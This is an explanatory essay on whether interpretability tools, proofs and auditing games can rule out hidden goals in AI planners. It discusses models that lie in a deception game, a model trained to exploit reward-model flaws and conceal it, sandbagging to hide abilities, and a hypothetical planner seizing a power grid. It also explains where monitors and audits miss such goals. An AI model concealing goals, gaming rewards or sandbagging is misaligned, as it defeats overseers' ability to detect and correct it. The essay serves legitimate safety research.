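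Researchers can't complete the list by enlarging the dictionary until nothing new turns up. New entries always turn up, because large dictionaries split features that small ones keep whole. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Anthropic describes dictionary size as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model. Splitting is harmless for many purposes, since the eleven parts of a safe San Francisco feature are probably safe too. But it's a serious problem for making a complete list, because researchers can't easily tell a new concept from a finer slice of an old one. Sonnet's larger dictionaries also contained earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so they were adding new concepts as well as splitting old ones.

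*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argues that a finished list of features may not make sense. A model might represent coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A large dictionary could learn nine separate entries, such as "red circle" and "red square", and miss the fact that the model uses only six features. An even larger one could have an entry for every activation in the training data, which would make its reconstruction perfect without helping anyone understand the model. The essay compares this to a Borges character who remembers everything and invents a separate name for every number, which defeats the purpose of a number system.

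The essay criticizes the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network's whole computation consists of features that each have their own direction and a meaning people can understand. The author accepts that many features are like this but doubts that all are. A safety argument that depends on a complete list of features requires this to be true of all of them.

A model may know some things without having a feature for each of them. The essay borrows an argument for this from Daniel Dennett, who also supplied the example of the queen that comes out early. When a person decides how to move a knight, she may picture the board, but then something has to decide how to move the knight on the pictured board. If that took another picture, the explanation would never end, so at some point there has to be machinery that produces the right move without representing the rule. Sonnet may likewise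 be able to name some London boroughs without having a feature for each, in which case some of the missing 40% don't exist. This doesn't help the inspector much, because even a list of every feature would omit the tacit goals described in the previous section.

### Are the labels right?

Since nobody can read millions of entries, language models usually write the labels, and other language models grade them. In a common grading method, the grader gets the label and some passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the feature was active on those words. If the grader is usually right, the label gets a high score.

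In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies had learned nothing, yet in many settings the labels for their features scored about as well as the labels for the real models' features. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, the scores fell to near chance.

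One explanation is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. It responds to "steel" in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a "steel" feature and label it accurately even though the network has learned nothing about steel. The scores missed a difference in the later layers, where features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts would, while those in the random models stayed tied to one word or a few. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also wider for smaller models. The result shows that a label can earn a high score without the feature being part of anything the model has learned, but it doesn't show that the labels for trained models are wrong.

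Templeton and colleagues graded labels in more depth for a few features they had chosen for being easy to interpret. When one of these features was strongly active, the text nearly always contained the concept on its label. The researchers had more trouble measuring how often a feature activates when its concept is present, which is what an inspector needs to know about a feature labelled "deception".

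*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry that checking labelled features could miss deception. The researchers adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the villains. They gave each language model a made-up transcript that put it in this role at the decisive moment, when the other players demanded to know whose side it was on. All 38 models tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined a published dictionary of features for one of Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed off during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions came on reliably.

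They also tried turning such features up and down in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In this version of the game, the teams were snails and slugs, and the model was the slugs' secret leader. The technique stopped the model from mentioning bananas, but the model kept claiming to be a snail whichever of the more than 100 deception features they turned down.

This is weak evidence by itself. The researchers call it preliminary, and they ran between 2 and 30 trials for each model. Lying is also part of the game, so the models may have been representing "playing my role well" rather than "deceiving someone". Even if they were, checking a list of features could still miss a hidden goal. A planner that concealed its purpose might represent what it was doing as tactful drafting, and an inspector watching the feature labelled "deception" would not detect the concealment.

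The activations may still contain the information. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave models 149 prompts that tempted them to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of features differed between responses that made the trade and responses that refused, which DeLeeuw and colleagues took as a sign that the models represent ethical decisions. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data", so the pattern may show only that one group of responses was about carrying out a trade.

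Some features may be impossible to label in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times has a variable that counts the repetitions but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* suggests that networks may have similar features, which no one could label by reading the text where they are active. The planner might have one that counts the drafts it has rejected. Such a feature would almost certainly be harmless, but inspectors would have to list it as unexplained, and a list with thousands of unexplained features can't support a claim about every feature.

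### Combinations and new situations

The planner could also do harm with features that are each harmless and correctly labelled. Any competent planner would need to represent which control software each supplier sells, how long a contract runs, and how far a plant is from the nearest competing supplier. If this planner also rates plants highly when the contract is long, the competitors are far away and the software is its own, the country will end up dependent on that software, even if no feature represents dependence.

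Claims about circuits, which Elhage and colleagues proposed for a different reason, could in principle cover combinations like this one. But the 12 million working features in Sonnet's largest dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs. At a million checks per second, checking every pair would take more than two years, and checking every group of three would take about nine million years. In practice nobody would check them all, because most features don't influence each other and inspectors could use the weights to see which ones do. Even that is hard, because features in superposition overlap, which can make two of them look connected when the connection has no useful function. Templeton and colleagues were increasingly worried that this would be a major obstacle to understanding circuits.

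The evidence on whether features keep their meaning in new situations is more encouraging. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature also switched on for pictures of the bridge. Many features also made sense in conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users, even though the training text contained none. If a feature can carry over from text to pictures, it's reasonable to hope it will also carry over from today's economy to the economy of year twenty-five.

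But the researchers noticed this because they knew what the Golden Gate Bridge looks like. Nobody can check whether a feature labelled "secure supply" will still mean secure supply in an economy that the planner has spent twenty years reshaping. The same essay on the strong feature hypothesis argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which can vary with context. While studying grammar in small models, its author found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in the test sentences. Across the whole dataset, many of these features were most active in much more specific contexts, so labelling them from the examples that activated them most would have missed their role in those sentences.

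### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well dictionary features from sparse autoencoders could be used to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detectors. These detectors did worse than ordinary probes, which also need much less compute. Because of this and similar work, the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, at least "for the moment".

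Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used simple methods without autoencoders to find flaws in datasets and to spot misleading correlations, such as an irrelevant cue that a detector relies on. The results were similar to those from sparse autoencoders, which had looked promising for both tasks. They add that autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is. Researchers had been treating the improved loss of newer designs as progress.

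None of these results tests enumerative safety directly. A probe detects harmful intent better than a dictionary does, but only after somebody has decided to look for it and collected examples. Listing every feature was supposed to reveal things that nobody was looking for, which a probe can't do. Still, harmful intent is a fairly ordinary concept with plenty of examples to learn from. If dictionaries capture it less well than a simple probe does, they are unlikely to capture rare and strange concepts any better.

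An earlier result from Templeton and colleagues favours dictionaries over probes. For a few concepts, they built probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find the matching features. They couldn't interpret the probes from the text that activated them most, and steering with the probes mostly failed, even where steering with the features worked. They expected the features' advantage to apply mainly when examples are scarce. Olah also objects more generally to looking only for what one expects to find. In an image-recognition network, the layer before the first real dog-head detector already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on this layer will "find" a dog-head detector that isn't there yet.

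At the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, announcing a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where researchers can measure their progress. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as reading what a model writes or training a probe, and designing new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

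Nanda used to hope that researchers would one day reverse-engineer models completely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, says he now has the more modest hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, and relying on other safety techniques to fill the gaps. In Sonnet's dictionaries, the gaps fall mostly on rare concepts. If gaps were random instead, monitoring that met Nanda's target would catch any given concept about 81% of the time, and would soon detect a planner that used a harmful concept repeatedly. Meeting the target would make monitoring much better than it is today, but it wouldn't provide the complete coverage that the government would need for its thirty-year programme.

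### Other ways to take a model apart

Developers could try to build models without superposition instead of untangling it after training. Bricken and colleagues tried this by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, and in some models only one. This eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model has to predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second arrangement predicts better, so training favours a neuron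 with two meanings. The researchers concluded that this approach can't produce language models whose neurons each mean one thing.

A newer proposal limits the weights instead. Training sets most of the connections between neurons to zero, so each neuron affects only a few others and an inspector has far fewer paths to follow. Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models this way in 2025 and could trace, for example, how a model picks the right quotation mark to close a string in a computer program. This makes circuits easier to read, which is what the dictionaries do worst. But Elhage and colleagues expected that a model without superposition would have to be much larger to perform as well as an ordinary one, and a developer racing to build the best planner would be reluctant to accept the extra size.

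Another group of methods takes an ordinary trained network and splits up its weights rather than its activations. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Suppose a toy network predicts steel output as 3 times the ore plus 2 times the scrap. One piece would hold the 3 and another the 2. For a plant that uses no scrap, an inspector could delete the second piece without changing the prediction. Researchers at Apollo Research demonstrated one such method on toy networks in 2025.

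These methods are attractive for finding hidden goals because the weights always contain the machinery for a response, even one that occurs once in ten billion tokens. But the methods still run the network on sample inputs to work out which weights belong together, so machinery that none of those inputs activates would be left unexplained. The inspector would at least know that there was an unexplained remainder, though in a large network it might be hard to tell from noise.

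Olah hopes that larger structures will make a long list manageable. Networks that recognise images have families of features, such as detectors for the same curve at different angles, and the connections between them follow the same pattern. He compares this to a database, which people can understand without reading every record if they know how it is organised. If the planner had a family of features of the form "region R depends on supplier S", inspectors could study the family once instead of checking thousands of entries. They would still have to check that no member behaved differently from the rest, because a dangerous feature could be such an exception. Most of Olah's examples come from image networks. Superposition has made similar structures much harder to find in language models, so he expects researchers will have to deal with superposition first.

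Nobody has yet published a complete list of a commercial language model's features using any of these methods. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't use a list, so their output can include a concept that no dictionary contains, as long as someone runs an input that activates it.

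## Why is ruling out a hidden goal harder than finding one?

Without a complete list of what the planner represents, inspectors have to search the planner for hidden goals. They can test anything suspicious they find, but if they find nothing, they have to decide how strongly that suggests there is no hidden goal.

Suppose inspectors find a feature suggesting that the planner favours putting its own software in charge of the grid. They can test this on new behaviour by writing twenty planning problems, each with two control systems that are equally good in every way they can think of, but only one of which runs on the planner's software. If the planner is indifferent, it should choose its own software about half the time, and the chance of it doing so in all twenty problems is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. If it does choose its own software all twenty times, inspectors who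 had given this goal a one-in-a-thousand chance should raise that to about 99.9%, assuming that a planner with the goal always chooses its own software. The planner might still have a legitimate reason that they forgot to equalise, but once somebody thinks of that reason, they can write twenty more problems that control for it.

Anthropic has built an AI agent that investigates other models by talking to them and examining them with interpretability tools. In one investigation, the tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by checking the model's behaviour.

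One finding like this is enough to show that something is wrong. But the claim that a model has no hidden goal also covers everything the agent didn't find, and the government would learn nothing about any other goal from twenty more problems about grid software. Anthropic lists the question "Did our audit catch everything?" among the major challenges for audits of this kind.

### What a clean audit is worth

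It is sometimes possible to prove a negative. Someone who looks into a garage and sees nothing can be certain that there is no car in it, because she would have seen one. But she learns very little about whether there is a mouse, because she could easily have missed it. Finding nothing is good evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found the thing.

An audit's sensitivity is the share of models with a hidden goal that it correctly flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of models without one that it flags by mistake, and a clean audit is one that reports no hidden goal. If p is the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then the probability afterwards is

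P(hidden goal | clean audit) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Imagine 1,000 planners, 100 of which have a hidden goal, so that p is 10%. An audit with a sensitivity of 58% flags 58 of the 100 and passes the other 42. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 harmless planners and passes 855. So 897 planners get a clean audit, and 42 of them, or 4.7%, have a hidden goal. Other sensitivities give these results:

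| Sensitivity | Planners with a hidden goal that pass, out of 100 | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85 | 9.0% |
| 58% | 42 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.12% |

If an audit has only a 15% chance of detecting a hidden goal, finding nothing barely lowers the probability that one exists. A detection rate this low is reasonable to consider, since Anthropic's agent found one planted goal in only 13% of its runs when it worked alone under realistic conditions.

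An alarm isn't conclusive either. At a sensitivity of 58%, the audit flags 103 planners, and only 58 of them have a hidden goal. But an alarm, unlike a clean audit, usually gives inspectors a lead, such as a feature or a strange habit, that they can test as they did with the grid software.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. With a sensitivity of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean audit would leave a 31% chance of a hidden goal if half of all such planners had one, and a 0.44% chance if only 1% did. Nobody can measure the starting probability by counting superhuman planners, so two officials could read the same clean audit and reasonably disagree about whether to sign. They should still agree on how much the audit changes the odds. At a sensitivity of 99% and the same false-alarm rate, a clean audit divides the odds of a hidden goal by 95, whatever they were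 before.

### What it costs to know the sensitivity

To use the table, researchers need to know the audit's sensitivity. They can measure it by planting goals in several models, auditing them all, and counting how many goals the audit misses.

Suppose the audit misses none in n models. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance drops to 5%:

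(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so m ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A perfect record on 300 models therefore supports a miss rate of at most about 1%, and a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 models. If the audit misses one goal, the 0.1% bound needs about 4,700. The approximation is rough for only ten models, but the exact bound is 26%, so an audit that found all ten planted goals could still miss a quarter of the goals planted in other models.

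The trials also have to be independent. Auditing one model 3,000 times would show only how reliably the audit finds that model's goal. Anthropic's agents make repeated audits much easier, because researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, whereas a human auditor can't repeat an audit once she knows the answer. But researchers would still need 3,000 models with substantially different goals. Training each model to promote a different brand of bottled water would be closer to running one trial than 3,000, because the goals would be so similar.

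The planted goals must also be representative of the ones inspectors are worried about. Anthropic acknowledges that the behaviours researchers implant may not resemble those of real models. If training a superhuman planner tends to produce goals that are harder to detect than planted ones, a perfect record on 3,000 models would overstate inspectors' ability to detect the planner's goals.

### Several tools with one blind spot

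Combining several mediocre tools would be much easier than building one excellent tool. If their misses were independent, three tools that each miss 10% of hidden goals would together miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

But the tools might fail on the same goals. Suppose that 5% of hidden goals are tacit, meaning they aren't represented in the activations, and that all three tools look only for goals that are. Each tool then misses this 5%, plus another 5% independently of the others. Together the three miss slightly more than 5% of hidden goals, about fifty times the 0.1% they would miss if all their failures were independent. Adding more tools of the same kind would hardly help. If the starting probability of a hidden goal is 10% and each tool independently gives a false alarm 5% of the time, three clean results would leave a 0.65% chance of a hidden goal, compared with 0.013% if the tools'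 misses were fully independent.

Inspectors can reduce this problem by choosing tools that fail in different ways. A behavioural test might catch a tacit goal, for instance, because the test doesn't depend on the planner representing the goal internally. But probes, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and behavioural tests all depend on someone giving the planner the right input, so they could all miss a goal with a rare trigger.

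Some researchers have suggested avoiding the search by running only the part of a model that people understand. If inspectors understood 99.9% of the planner and found that part harmless, they could discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. But today's dictionaries leave so much unexplained that a planner cut down this way would probably plan much worse, and the part inspectors kept could still contain mislabelled features.

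### Proofs instead of searches

A proof could cover every input, including those nobody tests. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to turn an understanding of how a network works into a mathematical guarantee of its performance. They trained 151 very small networks, each a one-layer version of the design behind language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and give the largest. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

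The researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number in a list. A network pays more attention to larger numbers, and raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The network then copies whatever it is paying attention to. Given 12, 50, 7 and 30, it attends almost entirely to the 50 and outputs 50. This explains why the networks usually succeed, but it isn't a proof, because small leftover effects in the weights could still change some answers.

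The most obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. There are 64<sup>4</sup> lists of four numbers, or about 17 million, which is manageable. Each extra number would multiply the work by at least 64, and the researchers could not do it for lists longer than four.

A shorter proof uses the network's design to show that the network must be right on the list 12, 50, 7, 30 if it is right on certain simpler lists, such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. A simpler list contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, so there are far fewer of them to check. The shortest proofs also use the explanation of how attention works. They group many of the small numbers together and assume the worst case for the whole group, instead of checking each number separately.

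| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Lists on which the network might be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Check only simple lists | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.31% | 787,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% | 5 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. It also depends on some clever tricks, and without one of them the guarantee dropped to 34.9%. A few of the 102 proof strategies that the researchers tried gave valid proofs but guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, which is useless for networks that are almost always right.

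The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases compound. The network's attention comes from multiplying several tables of weights together. Replacing the final product with a simpler table caused only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each table separately, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way, so their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

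As a rough illustration, suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each off by 1%. If the errors go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the result is typically off by about 10%. A proof that can't rule out all the errors going the same way has to allow for a result 2.7 times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in neural networks. If they are right, this would be a serious obstacle to proofs about networks with many layers.

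Proofs that used more understanding of how a network works tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. A short proof with a tight guarantee would therefore be good evidence that researchers had understood a network correctly.

Such a proof would still guarantee only an average. The second proof leaves 787,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and a planner with a hidden goal might need only one such situation to act on it. The same method could in principle use a different score, for example 1 for a harmless plan and 0 for a harmful one, but the guaranteed average would have to be extremely close to 1.

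### Estimates from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to ask what errors typically do rather than the worst they could do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been working on this idea for several years. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. A heuristic explanation uses this kind of reasoning to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, and a better argument can later correct it.

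*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses an example to show how a heuristic estimate differs from ordinary testing. Suppose somebody wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 and find that 530 do. A pollster would estimate 53% for the whole billion. A heuristic estimate starts from 50%, because there is no known reason for numbers to lean either way, and keeps that assumption for every unchecked number. Finding 30 more than the expected 500 therefore raises the estimate only to about 50.000003%.

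ARC's rule is never to assume that the unseen behaviour of a model, or of any part of it, resembles the behaviour already seen. Under this rule, a thousand good plans from the industrial planner in testing would not count as evidence about the next one, so inspectors would have to derive their confidence from the weights.

Calculating risk from a planner's internals could be especially useful for rare events. Suppose that a number inside a planner follows a bell curve across cases, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the planner seizes the grid whenever the number exceeds 5. This happens about once in 3.5 million cases. There is a 75% chance that it would never happen in a million test runs, but anyone who knew the curve and the threshold could calculate the risk without any test runs.

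In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did something similar for simple networks with random weights. They started from the known distribution of inputs and calculated how the first layer's activations would be distributed, including their averages, their spread and how they vary together. They used this to calculate the same things for the second layer, and so on to the output. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method was around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

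The method was also good at estimating small probabilities. It could estimate the chance of an event that happens once in about 570,000 cases, with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. With the same amount of computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than one in 5,695. Wu and colleagues hope that developers could eventually use such estimates to train models to avoid disasters that never came up in training.

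But these networks were untrained, and their random weights are easier to analyse because, on average, their effects follow simple statistical laws. Training creates structure that breaks those laws, and a hidden goal would be part of that structure. Wu and colleagues say that their method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, and they leave trained ones as an open problem. ARC has launched a public contest to improve the estimates, but it also concerns random networks.

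Progress has been much slower for trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers fully explained one with 10 weights, which handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. They divided all possible inputs into six regions, derived a simple formula for the output in each, and calculated the error rate from the weights in a few steps. Measuring it as accurately by testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

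Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) more or less understand a neural network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. Large language models have billions or more. The 432-weight network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. A few of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one entry left out, but most of the others have too many connections to interpret in this way. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on sampled inputs.

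ARC at least has a proposal for recognising a complete explanation, which the researchers who built Sonnet's dictionaries lacked. Each check on the weights that could have come out differently adds bits to the explanation's total, and a yes-or-no check adds one. The explanation of the network with 10 weights used 14 checks of signs and sizes and 4 comparisons, at one bit each, and two near-equalities, at 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. An explanation is complete if this total, plus any remaining surprise about the network's performance, is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. If the sum is larger, some of the structure that training created is still unexplained.

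An explanation of a planner's good performance might omit a hidden goal. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised a related worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). An explanation can cover only so much, and he thought nobody knew how to make it cover the right things. A goal that contributed nothing to the planner's performance in training would be easy to leave out. ARC also expected at the time to accept some facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It was hard to say why ARC shouldn't accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

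ARC changed its position in 2026. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, including the value of the queen in chess, and to rely on data only for facts about the outside world. It also wants a single explanation, about as large as the model, that would grow during training and help answer any typical question about the network. This target is clearer and would leave less room for a hidden goal, but it is also much more ambitious.

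In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's returning executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC's plan needs every regularity in a network's behaviour to have an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also needs finding those explanations to be not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. If the plan fails, the director thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

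### What the claim would have to be

Both proofs and heuristic estimates need an exact statement to work on. It is hard to write "the planner has no hidden goal" as mathematics, unlike a simpler claim such as "the network gives the largest number."

One option is to describe the planner's behaviour. Let M be the planner, D a distribution of situations it might face, and C a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic plan and 0 for any other. The claim is then that

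P[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ δ, for x drawn from D

where δ is some very small number. For the industrial programme, C would have to recognise a plan that leaves the country dependent on the planner's software after twenty years. A government with such a detector could simply run it on the plan.

In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, ARC researchers and others considered using neural networks for the missing pieces. One network would turn random numbers into realistic situations, and another would classify whether the outcome was a catastrophe. Since both networks are calculations, the whole claim would become formal. But people would have to train these networks on real data, so inspectors would need grounds to trust them too. The claim would also cover only what the second network classifies as a catastrophe.

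Another option is to describe the planner's reasons. A planner could count as having no hidden goal if changing its beliefs about which plan leads to any outcome outside a permitted list never changes which plan it chooses, as long as the permitted effects stay the same. This comes closer to what the government wants to know, and would cover tacit goals as well as explicit ones. But it needs formal definitions of a belief and an outcome, and researchers haven't even agreed on a definition of a feature. The permitted list would also be hard to write. A planner that wants cheap steel has good reason to want reliable power to make it, so whoever writes the list would have to decide how much control over the grid counts as reliable power.

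ARC's plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and notes that people have long tried to capture morality in a concise set of rules, without much success.

### Goals that somebody hid on purpose

Under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, someone can tamper with a network in some ways that no feasible inspection of the finished weights would detect. So a government that bought a planner from a supplier it didn't trust would have to ask how the supplier had made the planner, however good the government's inspectors were.

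Ordinary training need not produce anything like this. It adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the network's performance, and nobody chooses the weights to defeat an inspector. The cryptographic argument is about what an adversary could do, and it gives no reason to think that training would produce the same disguise by accident. A network can still be hard to read when nobody has hidden anything in it, as with ARC's 432-weight network.

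Developers also have access to the training process, which a buyer may not. ARC wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. If the planner learned that a certain kind of contract makes a region dependent on one supplier, that fact would also go into the explanation, and the estimate of catastrophic risk could account for it even if no human had known it. The ARC researcher thinks that extracting all such facts from a finished model would be completely infeasible, but that collecting them during training is probably possible. Nobody has yet shown how to do this, and the researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

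## What have auditing games shown?

Researchers can't count the hidden goals that audits miss in ordinary models, because they don't know which of those models have one, so they plant goals themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the audit. A model deliberately given such a fault is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

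### One motive behind dozens of habits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a language model with a planted objective, and three of the teams found it. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate into every recipe. To win, a team had to find the motive behind this and the model's other odd habits.

People can't grade millions of chatbot responses by hand, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused Anthropic's model, explain that it had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and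 lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal this. Its hidden goal was to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not this helped the user.

An auditor who notices that the model adds chocolate to recipes has found only a symptom of its hidden goal. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. Their version also exploited reward-model flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. This is some evidence that the model had a general goal, since separately learned habits would not have spread to new cases.

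Two methods that sometimes exposed the model's flaws in Anthropic's game almost always failed on the rebuilt model. In the game, making the model write the user's next message instead of its own revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a third-person description of an assistant did so in 11.4%. A sparse autoencoder found one feature that was active both when the rebuilt model exploited a flaw and when it read about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama, this feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an inspector reading its label might well have ignored it. The researchers didn't run a game with the rebuilt model, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone win.

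In a later post, Anthropic explained that interpretability tools had helped auditors win the original game by leading them to the training data that caused the problem. A government that bought its industrial planner from a supplier might not have that data. Even if it did, the data might contain no document describing a goal that arose by accident.

### Agents in place of human auditors

Four teams are too few to measure how well a method works, and Anthropic found it almost impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. In July 2025, the company introduced three AI agents that could do different parts of an audit.

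The investigator that flagged a model for recommending bottled water too often also played the 2025 game. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and used another process to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the hidden goal, at least one would find it about 75% of the time. But copies of one agent may all pursue the same wrong idea, so their chances may not be independent. Somebody would also have to recognise the right report among the ten. Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, so the agent might do worse on a model that wasn't used to develop it.

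A different agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes to it. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Checking for one specified fault is easier than searching for unknown ones. A government could use such an agent to test whether the planner favours its own software, but somebody would first have to think of that possibility.

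The last agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many other suspicious transcripts, which a person had to review.

### The game with innocent models

These results don't cover audits of models with nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that included such models. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can, to hide an ability. For example, a planner that knew how to take control of a power grid might fail a test of whether it could. Sandbagging is a hidden behaviour and need not involve a hidden goal, but auditors face a similar problem in finding it.

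A team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers and three were innocent, but any of them could have odd habits that didn't affect its test scores. A second team of the same size had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win clearly, it had to give at least 90% for every sandbagger and at most 50% for every innocent model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

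The auditors first practised on five simpler models for 40 person-hours, and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The real game had two phases:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Main methods | Reading transcripts, varying the prompts, deception probes | Training the models on up to 16 worked examples |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

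In phase one, the auditors identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. In phase two, they identified the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of five verdicts right, fewer than the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would give on average.

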